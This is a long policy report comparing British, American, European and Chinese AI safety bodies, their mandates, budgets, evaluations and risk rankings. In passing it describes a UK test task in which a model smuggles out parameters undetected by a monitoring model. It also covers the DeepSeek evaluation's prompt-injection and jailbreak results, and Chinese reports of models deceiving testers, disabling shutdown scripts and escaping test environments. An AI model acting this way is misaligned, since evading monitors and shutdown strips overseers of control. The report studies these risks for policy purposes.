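# How Chinese and Western AI safety institutes rank risks, and what work they can still do together

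## What the institutes are and how their priorities can be read

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that studies, tests or advises on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Britain and the United States founded the first two in November 2023, and by February 2025 ten jurisdictions had one. The British and American institutes concentrate on the danger that AI will help someone build a weapon or attack computer networks. Chinese bodies pay more attention to harms from everyday uses of AI, such as fraud and false content, though they now list catastrophic risks too. It is hard to judge how deep this difference goes, or what work the two sides could still do together, without knowing what kind of body each one is. Some are laboratories, one is a standards committee, and China's official counterpart is a network of existing institutions.

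### From Bletchley to Paris

The British government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China attended and signed the closing declaration, and Britain and the United States used the occasion to announce their institutes. The British one, UK AISI, grew out of a taskforce the government had set up that April with £100 million. The American one opened inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada followed in 2024. The European Union also set up its AI Office that year, which unlike the others is also a regulator.

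At the Seoul summit in May 2024, several governments agreed to link their institutes in a group that this report calls the Network (named the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025). China was not among the ten initial members when the Network first met in November 2024, but DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) records that individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings. There is no public sign that China has become a member since.

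Both founding institutes then lost the word "safety" from their names. In February 2025 the British government renamed its own the AI Security Institute, and in June the Commerce Department turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in October 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes the order. CAISSI is the same unit as CAISI, and most of its published work carries the older name.

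The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is much larger than CAISI. It reports annual funding of £66 million, more than 100 technical staff, and access to leading models before their release. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the total workforce at roughly 100, so the headcount is approximate, and reports that the institute found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British sum, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), and has had no permanent head for months.

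Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model. CAISI works through voluntary agreements, and CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI among the firms that have signed new ones. An executive order of June 2026 told agencies to design a scheme under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* (2026) describes a bill of November 2026 that would make reviews compulsory but assign them to the National Security Agency.

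China took longer to form an institute. In July 2024 the Communist Party leadership set a goal of creating an AI safety supervision system, without specifying which risks it meant. Over the following months, groups in Beijing and Shanghai opened their own institutes, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs this contest from interviews and Chinese documents. The contest ended in February 2025, when the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presented itself at a side event of the Paris AI summit as China's counterpart to other countries' institutes.

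CnAISDA has eight members. Tsinghua University supplies its address and telephone number, and the others include Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the industry ministry. The network mainly represents China abroad and also advises the government. As of mid-2025 it did not test models itself, though several members did. One member, an industrial research centre called CCID, has little record in AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to run the office, or to represent the "development" in the network's name.

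CnAISDA's official standing is unclear. DigiChina found no clear indication that it was a government office, though some of its members are under ministries and all are subject to state supervision. Singer and colleagues find its leaders' claims of government backing credible, but could not establish what the relationship is. The arrangement gives Beijing a voice in international talks without requiring it to choose one institution over its rivals or impose tests on its own companies.

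Two other Chinese bodies come up often but are not part of CnAISDA. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) serves the municipality of Beijing and is led by Zeng Yi, a scientist who is also one of CnAISDA's experts. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the cyberspace regulator.

| Body | What it is | Part of the state? | Tests models? | Can it compel anyone? |
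|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Research organisation, in the Cabinet Office since July 2026 | Yes | Yes, before and after release | No; developers give access by agreement |
| CAISI (now CAISSI) | Unit of the US Commerce Department, at NIST | Yes | Yes, before and after release | No; voluntary agreements |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission | Yes, of the EU | It has the power to | Yes; it can demand documents and changes, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover |
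| CnAISDA | Network of eight Chinese institutions | Unclear | No, but some members do | No known power |
| CAICT (member) | Think tank in the industry ministry | Yes | Yes | No known power |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI (members) | Research institutes | Government-backed | Yes | No known power |
| Tsinghua University (member) | University; CnAISDA's contact point | Under state supervision | Known more for policy work and dialogue | No |
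| Beijing-AISI | Institute for the Beijing municipality | Municipal role | Apparently | No known power |
| TC260 | Committee of the national standards body | Yes | No; it writes standards for testing | Not through its framework, which is voluntary |

### The vocabulary of risk

A deployment harm comes from AI as people, firms and states actually use it, such as when a fraudster clones a daughter's voice and phones her father for money. CBRN risk is the risk that AI helps someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for instance by correcting an amateur's mistakes in making a nerve agent. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. An example would be a program that has copied itself to outside servers and keeps running after its developer switches off the original.

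Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from a model compared with other available means. If 10 in 100 novices can complete a task with a search engine, and 30 in 100 can do so with a search engine and a model, the uplift is 20 percentage points. A model that only repeats what the search engine would have found gives no uplift. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes a plan to study cyber misuse in a similar way, by comparing how well less skilled people complete cyber tasks with access to AI models and how well others do with the internet alone.

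A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would cause severe harm if someone misused the model or if it acted on its own. UK AISI built one for self-replication by breaking it into smaller abilities and writing 50 tasks to cover them. In one task, the model has to smuggle out an AI system's parameters while doing a legitimate job, without a second model detecting it.

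Such tests differ from a compliance test, which measures only whether a model agrees to help. For its work on crime, UK AISI wrote a set of questions, including one on how to embezzle from a company without alerting the auditors. It put many rewordings of them to several models and had another model grade each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The institute notes that this measures only compliance, in single text exchanges. A model could fail the test badly and still give a criminal no uplift, so two institutes that both report "safety tests" may have measured different things.

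Translation adds a difficulty because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". It is used in the Chinese terms for "national security", "cybersecurity" and "AI safety". When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the Chinese translation could have stayed the same. A more serious problem is that *anquan* was already used in Chinese AI policy before the present international sense of AI safety had settled, as in the framework for AI *anquan* that CAICT published in 2018. China's 2023 rules on generative AI required providers to carry out *anquan* evaluations, which, according to Singer and colleagues, were mainly meant to prevent politically sensitive output. An English summary can correctly translate these as "safety evaluations", but a British reader will imagine a different kind of evaluation.

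### What counts as evidence of a priority

An institute's mandate is the first place to look for its priorities, but official descriptions of a mandate can differ, as they do for CAISI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the unit's official page, commits it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". In a slide presentation of March 2026, NIST (2026) gave five focus areas for the same unit: adoption of AI in the American economy, an international environment that favours American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries. Weapons are not on that list, and someone who had only the slides would take CAISI for a trade and competitiveness office. The official page partly supports that reading, since it also charges the unit with resisting burdensome foreign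 regulation and securing American dominance of international standards.

A change of name is even weaker evidence of an institute's priorities. When the British institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, its chair, Ian Hogarth, told SC Magazine UK that security had been the focus from the start. He may partly have been managing how the change looked, but the new name alone doesn't show whether the institute's priorities changed.

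An institute's budget is harder to fake than its mission statement, but it is only a rough guide to priorities. The gap between £66 million and $10 million shows that Britain funds its institute far better, but not that the US government cares proportionately less about AI-assisted attacks. In December 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement on what the latest models mean for encryption, which The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) summarises. None of that work appears in CAISI's budget. A total also doesn't show how an institute divides its money between biology, hacking and fraud. The measure hardly works for CnAISDA, because its members keep their own staff and programmes.

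The tests an institute runs are probably the best guide to its priorities, since they take up the time of scarce experts. But outsiders see only the published tests. UK AISI places "dual-use science", its term for scientific ability that could also help someone make weapons, second among its six risk domains, but declines to describe the work. Anyone who counted its public evaluations would find a lot on hacking and little on biology, and might wrongly conclude that biology is a low priority.

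Missing publications are also a problem on the American side. The Associated Press reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking in August 2026 why reports on particular systems had ceased. However, NIST's list of recent work includes guidance on responding to incidents, issued under the new CAISSI name, so the centre seems to have stopped publishing only its assessments of individual models. Singer and colleagues warn that the quality and nature of Chinese institutions' evaluations are sometimes unclear.

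That leaves the risks that official documents name. This evidence is the easiest to collect, but also the easiest to produce, since adding a line on biological weapons to a voluntary framework takes little effort. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), in *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* (2024), found that an early draft of TC260's technical standard for generative AI mentioned "long-term risks", among them deception by AI and the production of biological weapons. When TC260 began to turn the standard into a more authoritative national one, the first draft left those risks out. A risk can thus appear in guidance but be missing from the rules that companies have to test against, so a document's force matters as much as its contents.

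### An institute's priorities are not its country's

All of this evidence concerns institutes, and using it to compare countries, as people often do, is unsafe because states divide the work differently. In Britain and America, the police, consumer protection agencies and financial regulators deal with fraud, whether or not the fraudster uses AI. The UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) shows this division in the July 2026 reorganisation, which moves UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, puts online safety and disinformation in the culture department, and sends the Public Sector Fraud Authority to the Department for Work and Pensions. Even if UK AISI published nothing on scams, we could infer little about how seriously Britain takes them.

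Criminal misuse is one of the AI Security Institute's six domains, and its *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* names impersonation scams among the crimes that AI already assists. The institute is also exploring ways to combat child sexual abuse material. So even at the level of the institute, British work covers more than pathogens and hacking, contrary to the common picture.

The same caution applies in reverse to TC260, which writes guidance for the whole economy, for banks and hospitals as much as for the few companies that build the most advanced models. Its framework covers bias, misinformation, cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons and loss of control, and a general standards committee ought to cover that many risks. UK AISI's agenda is a plan for its research, so the two documents would differ even if both governments ranked every risk identically.

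A fairer comparison matches bodies by what they do. TC260 is comparable to NIST in its standards work, and CnAISDA to the Western institutes in their meetings with foreign counterparts. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory are the nearest Chinese equivalents to UK AISI and CAISI in testing. Beijing-AISI is more like New York's state testing programme than it is like any national institute. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* (2026) describes that programme, which launched in November 2026 and has more than 80 scientists working on models already open to the public.

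Compared this way, the two sides look closer in some areas. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions for language models, covers help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons alongside toxic content. Singer and colleagues judge that CnAISDA is closer to the British and American institutes' founding concern with catastrophe than the newer French and Indian institutes are. Other differences remain. CAICT's testing platform, Fangsheng, checks a model's answers for gender bias, violent content and what IAPS translates as "public order and morality". The last category has no parallel in UK AISI's six domains.

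As of mid-2025, China had no equivalent of UK AISI, a national body with a clear official mandate to test the most advanced models on the government's behalf. That may partly explain why Chinese evidence on weapons risk is thin in places.

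## Why the British and American institutes put weapons and cyber attack first

The case for putting weapons and cyber attack first is that these harms could be vast and irreversible, and that governments know things about them that AI companies do not. Britain and the United States both wrote this focus into their institutes' mandates in 2025, less than four months apart. Their reasons only partly overlapped, and the American institute was also given the job of assessing rival countries' AI specifically, which the British institute does not have.

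### Two renamings and an executive order

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, links the new name to chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". That was probably true of its weapons and cyber research, but the announcement added work on criminal misuse, by a new team working with the Home Office (Britain's interior ministry), and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech.

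Kyle (2025) gave his reasons ten days later in a letter to the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that AI capabilities relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months, and that Britain could not seize the technology's benefits without dealing with its risks. The British remit also covered loss of control. Citing the International AI Safety Report, he warned that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

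On 3 June 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, replaced the US AI Safety Institute with CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists six tasks, and only one, the evaluation of national security risks, mentions weapons. Two others require the centre to assess the capabilities and adoption of "adversary" AI systems and to look in them for back doors, other covert behaviour and "malign foreign influence". The remaining three cover voluntary standards, coordination with defence and intelligence agencies, and the defence of American interests abroad.

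Kyle presented security as a condition for adopting AI widely. Lutnick instead presented the narrower remit as relief for American companies, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promising that innovators would no longer face such limits. Despite these different reasons, the two institutes ended up testing for much the same dangers.

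A year later, the White House set separate rules for one of those dangers, cyber attack. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires agencies to build a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, decides which models cross it. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency run the process. NIST, CAISI's parent, is involved only through the commerce secretary, whom those agencies must consult.

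That threshold does not depend on a model's abilities in biology or chemistry. A model that could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent but was poor at hacking would not be a covered model, so the order's scheme for early government access would not apply to it. Most of the order's other provisions also deal with hacking. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse through which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can find and patch software flaws, and the attorney general must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

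Recent events largely explain this emphasis. Anthropic's Mythos and other models able to carry out cyber attacks had disrupted the administration's hands-off policy, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (Hindustan Times, carrying a Wall Street Journal report). Biology returned in the voluntary accord that Trump and several technology executives signed in September 2026, which names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats (Indian Defense News, *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand*, 2026). The remit of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that followed in October, also includes cybersecurity and biosecurity, and the group has 120 days to produce recommendations (TechRadar, *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*).

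### The case for a narrow remit

Supporters of the focus start from the size of the possible harm. A government can't recall an engineered virus once it is spreading, so it needs to know what a model can do before anyone tries to make one, whereas a bank can refund a fraud victim and tighten its checks after the first hundred cases. Even a small chance of such harm matters, because an attack that would kill a million people and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year has an expected toll of a thousand deaths a year. But nobody has measured that probability, and if it is a hundred times lower, the expected toll falls to ten. Lutnick's department speaks of "demonstrable risks", but a test can only demonstrate a capability. Whether someone will use it to cause a catastrophe remains a matter of judgement.

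A more practical reason is that governments hold secret knowledge that companies lack. A company may be able to tell that its model has answered a question about a pathogen correctly, but it is much less able to tell whether the answer supplies the step at which real weapons programmes have failed, because states keep that information classified. The British institute therefore assesses dual-use science together with the defence ministry's laboratory. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, American developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then measure what the models are able to do, not just whether they refuse. Specialists from across the government can take part in the tests, and the agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

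There is also a case for intervening at the model itself. Few companies build the most capable models, and when one of them repairs a flaw before release, it repairs it for every user at once. Fraud, by contrast, also passes through banks, telephone networks and advertising platforms, each of which can stop some of it. The British institute has some results that support this argument. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI.

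The argument is weaker for open-weight models. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't fix their copies, and users can remove the safeguards. A government test before release would still be useful, but only if the developer agreed. An institute will often have to test a foreign open-weight model after its release, when the results can warn defenders but can't keep the model from attackers.

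Supporters add that a narrow remit can survive a change of government. The American record partly supports this. When Lutnick rebuilt the institute that the Biden administration had founded, FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its primary role as "more or less the same". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, said the core mission continued because of bipartisan support. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, disagreed, seeing a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. FedScoop's description fits the testing tasks, which did continue, while Carvao's fits what Lutnick said about regulation and the new work on international competition.

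Since then, CAISI has kept its remit but lost some of its influence. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's newest models shortly before the administration put export controls on them, but Transformer found that its evaluations had little effect on the decision. In the same period the executive order gave the NSA a job that some officials thought CAISI was already doing. CAISI's focus on national security risks may have made it easier to sideline, because agencies with more power and better access to secret information could claim the same work. A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would protect CAISI by writing its role into law.

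### What the two institutes test

UK AISI divides its research on risk into six domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The last two include how society copes with widespread AI and how models sway people's beliefs, so the programme is wider than the announcement in Munich suggested, and the institute has the budget to support it.

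The American centre has to choose more carefully. Transformer estimates that the centre has about $15 million for 2026, which includes its regular budget and part of a $10 million federal technology fund loan spread over two years. By that estimate, the British institute has almost six times as much money. It also has more than three times the staff. The bill in Congress would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million.

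CAISI had nevertheless completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. It announced the total alongside its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found that the Commerce Department had deleted the announcement within a week. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal. In June officials also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the executive order. Testing continued, but outsiders can see the results of only a few evaluations.

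One product that did reach the public is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI built with the centre. The questions cover areas such as molecular design and synthesis, and they are deliberately ambiguous, because the same process may make a useful substance or a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best scored roughly 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. More worryingly, models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

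A score on DualChem's question set can't establish how much uplift a novice gets, although Scale describes DualChem as a way to study this. A model might answer 67% of the questions correctly and add nothing to what a patient novice could find online. It could also fail most of them and still supply the one step the novice was missing. American evaluation methods are still unsettled, and NIST only released the draft guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for public comment on 24 November 2026.

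### When the model comes from a rival

CAISI's best-known publication is its evaluation of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose open-weight models became popular worldwide in early 2025. The centre compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. The White House's AI Action Plan had called for such evaluations. The centre concluded in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that the Chinese models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption.

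The security results came from two kinds of test. In the first, an AI agent worked for a user while an attacker tried to slip it malicious instructions. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow the attacker's instructions, and in simulation they sent phishing messages, ran malware or stole data. The second was a jailbreaking test, in which harmful requests are worded to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* gives these figures, and also reports that DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models and that one American model did comparable work for 35% less.

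The gap between 94% and 8% is too wide to be explained by chance or the choice of questions. But it measures only compliance, and CAISI also found DeepSeek less capable, which makes the finding on safeguards somewhat less alarming. The figure of "12 times" is also hard to interpret alone, since it could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

The choice of models for comparison is open to objection too. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, while GPT-5 and Opus 4 run on their developers' servers, where the company can add further filters and watch for abuse. That difference, rather than country of origin, may explain part of the gap. Including gpt-oss, which anyone can download, only partly addresses this problem. In the political test, CAISI counted only one government's narratives, so the result can't show whether American models have a slant of their own.

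None of the headline findings concerns biological or chemical weapons, and none reports a back door. Several concern price, performance and popularity, which have little to do with safety in any sense and fit better under the part of CAISI's mandate that covers international competition. CAISI even presented as a finding that use of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Lutnick himself drew the commercial conclusion, calling reliance on the company's models "dangerous and shortsighted" (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

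Suspicion of a rival's AI can be reasonable. A hostile government could press a company to hide a weakness in its product, so a hospital that depends on foreign software has reason to check it. CAISI's mandate covers two kinds of danger, and its DeepSeek report doesn't separate them. A model may be dangerous because of what it can do or how easily others can abuse it, and its maker can then improve it. But if the danger is that people use a Chinese model at all, no improvement by DeepSeek would help.

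"A security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from," Kyle told the Commons committee, and he ordered the British institute to take a leading role in testing models of any origin, "open or closed". Under that rule, a Chinese and an American model with equal abilities and safeguards should receive the same verdict. CAISI, the American institute, is required to assess the capabilities of both countries' models, but to search for foreign influence and covert behaviour only in adversaries' models.

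The American practice continued after the order to stop publishing. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, after officials had given the order. One exception doesn't prove a policy of publishing only on Chinese models. If that became the policy, readers would have government evidence about the weaknesses of Chinese AI but nothing to compare it with.

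### A European list with a law behind it

The European Union lists much the same severe risks, but as part of a wider system. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which the European Commission published in July 2025, has a chapter requiring developers of the most powerful models to always assess four risks: CBRN risk, loss of control, large-scale cyber attack, and "harmful manipulation", which means using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or important decision-makers. They must also look for other risks of comparable scale, including risks to fundamental rights. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties it spells out come from the AI Act, so companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

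| Risk | UK texts on the renaming, February 2025 | CAISI's mandate, June 2025 | US order, June 2026 | EU code's fixed list, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cyber attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Not by name | No | Yes |
| Fraud and similar crime | Yes | No | Only with hacking | No |
| Manipulation of beliefs | Not by name | Only from adversaries' AI | No | Yes |
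| Bias and discrimination | Ruled out | No | No | No |

Bias is also missing from the European list, but the AI Act covers it elsewhere. The Act places duties on those who supply or use AI for decisions such as hiring, lending and school admissions, and it bans some practices outright, including certain forms of surveillance. European legislators could keep the list for models short because other parts of the Act cover harms from how AI is used.

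### Who examines the other harms

Critics of the two renamings say that Britain and America have kept a short list of risks and dropped the rest. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes one who was "deeply concerned" that the British government had removed bias from the institute's scope. He warned that this could leave a whole range of harms to people and society neglected, although the government had earlier promised that the institute would address them. The AI Now Institute objects on different grounds in its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*. It sees the partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a sign of growing government interest in using advanced AI for defence, and argues that such systems introduce security weaknesses of their own.

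Kyle answered that other parts of his department deal with bias. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports technical and social remedies for discrimination, and the department's programme on AI assurance (methods for checking that organisations adopt AI responsibly). This is a fair reply to the charge that the government had dropped the subject, but it is weaker against the charge that nobody tests for bias, because a scheme that supports remedies doesn't examine the leading models before release, and Kyle named no body that would.

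The argument for intervening at the model also applies to bias. If a thousand hiring tools run on one model, a bias in that model reaches all of them, and so would a repair made before release. A defender of the institute could rightly say that discrimination is best tested where it happens, because whether a hiring tool treats women unfairly depends on the employer's data and on how managers use the scores, and a laboratory can't see either. But that doesn't remove the case for fixing the model, so the exclusion of bias has to rest on the other arguments, that the harm is less catastrophic and that assessing it requires no state secrets. Both are reasonable grounds for giving the work to a body other than UK AISI, but not for leaving it undone.

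The gap is wider in the United States. Lutnick didn't assign discrimination or privacy to anyone in his statement, and security officials have gained influence since. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, said the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy. He said this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

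Secrecy also makes the weapons and cyber work harder to check. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the White House's cyber office declined in November 2026 to produce key documents on its voluntary testing scheme. It did so even though the administration had reached an agreement in September with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for the documents. Some of the material may deserve protection, since a detailed account of how a model fails can serve as instructions for an attacker. But this doesn't obviously apply to the scheme's rules, and without them outsiders can't judge whether the government tests well even for the dangers it has put first.

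## Why Chinese bodies give harms in everyday use so much weight

The Chinese argument for tackling everyday harms first is partly that they are already happening. Fraudsters are cloning voices now, while an epidemic started with a model's help is still only a forecast. Chinese officials and researchers also say that the state is responsible for social order, that the country needs AI to spread through its economy, and that a system's danger depends on where and how widely people use it as well as on what the model can do.

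The state's duty to keep order covers many kinds of risk. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) calls for prompt action against risks to people's lawful rights, the public interest, national security and human survival. A government that takes responsibility for all of these will spend much of its time on the harms that citizens complain about, which rarely include hypothetical threats such as pathogens that nobody has made yet.

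TC260 writes in a single sentence that development and safety deserve equal weight and that AI innovation is the top priority. The day after the release, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun mentioned only the equal weight, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report by the industry ministry's think tank, CAICT, offers a way to reconcile the two. Innovation creates new uses for AI and those uses drive more innovation, but this "flywheel" can last only if companies build safety into its core. On that view, a deepfake scam harms more than the person it robs, because it also makes everyone else warier of AI products.

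Chinese experts can give everyday harms this much weight without thinking that catastrophe is impossible. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, says that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently (The Standard, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026).

### Harms already on record

The fullest evidence for starting with present harms comes from the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a study published in November 2026. Zeng Yi of Beijing-AISI led it with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. CAICT, Alibaba, Huawei and the British Standards Institution were among the contributors, but the writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* states that its conclusions do not represent any individual, institution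 or country, and it does not cover military uses of AI.

The writers sort risks into five families:

| Family | What it covers | How the writers judge the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Fraud, cyber attacks, access to dangerous knowledge | Many incidents and rapid growth; substantial harm |
| Information integrity | Deepfakes and other false or misleading content | Substantial harm, reaching more people; detection is unreliable |
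| Critical systems | Failures and overreliance in healthcare, finance, transport and government | Harm is increasing and could become large |
| Social cognition and structure | Effects on jobs, education and independent judgement | Limited harm now, but it accumulates |
| Catastrophic and existential | Loss of control, deception, self-replication, spread of dangerous capabilities | Little real-world exposure; mostly tests and expert opinion |

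They call misuse, information integrity and critical systems the most pressing risks, based on safety tests, incident records and expert judgement. The incident records come from a tracker run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It logged about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024, 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. The tracker counts media reports, which software sorts automatically, so the total would also rise if newspapers wrote more about AI. The writers warn against using the total to measure how often harm occurs.

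Some of the slower harms have better evidence. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students, an AI tutor that could give students the answers raised their practice scores. In later exams without the tutor, they scored about 17% lower than students who had never used AI. The evidence on jobs is weaker. The Bank of Korea found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and 268,000 of those jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. It couldn't separate the effect of AI from other causes.

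The writers decide what needs attention first by asking how urgent a situation is and how bad its consequences could be. Urgency depends on how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how long there is to intervene. The severity of the consequences depends on how far they reach, how long they last and whether anyone can reverse them. The writers judge all of this qualitatively, without numerical thresholds. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, CAICT uses a similar method with three variables, two of which are severity and likelihood.

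Different harms need different responses. Platforms should contain a wave of scams quickly, while governments should track the effects on employment over years and adjust worker training. If a harm could be vast and irreversible, developers should test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set limits in advance and keep the ability to shut the system down.

The writers treat catastrophic risk separately because nobody knows how likely it is or what would trigger it, but they don't consider it minor. They say humanity has no rigorous scientific guarantee that it could control an artificial superintelligence, and they want research towards superintelligence to proceed cautiously until developers have established that it is safe.

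The ranking depends partly on the method and on how risks are grouped into families. An incident tracker records only past events, so a one-time, irreversible disaster isn't counted until it occurs. The Chinese-led study also puts cyber attack and access to dangerous knowledge in the same family as fraud, so its top group includes some of the risks that the British and American institutes put first. If those two risks had their own family, the contrast with the Western list would be easier to measure, and possibly smaller.

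The study also rates how well 24 countries are prepared, using 22 indicators and public information up to 31 August 2026. Under institutions and organisation, 51% of the ratings showed fairly stable arrangements, compared with 36% under verification and compliance. Sixteen countries had stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, but only six had them for reporting incidents and near misses. Fewer than 40% of countries had them for adversarial testing and safety audits. High-income countries did better overall.

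The comparison is not meant as a ranking of countries, and its reliance on public information means it gives little credit for classified testing of the kind the United States does. Still, the gaps hurt both sets of priorities. Authorities that receive no incident reports will be slow to notice a new kind of scam, and a country without skilled testers can't check a model for dangerous abilities before its release.

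### Three classes of risk

TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's cybersecurity week. TC260 drafted the text with research institutes and companies, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the announcement on the state news agency's website. The framework divides risks into inherent, application and derivative risks.

Inherent risks are weaknesses in the technology itself, including its data and the computers it runs on. A model may make up facts, absorb bias from its training data or contain a back door planted by an attacker. TC260 also lists the risk that models will deceive their testers, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. It cites reports that some models disabled a shutdown script and others broke out of a test environment into real systems outside. Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, had warned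 about such escapes two weeks earlier, The Standard reports.

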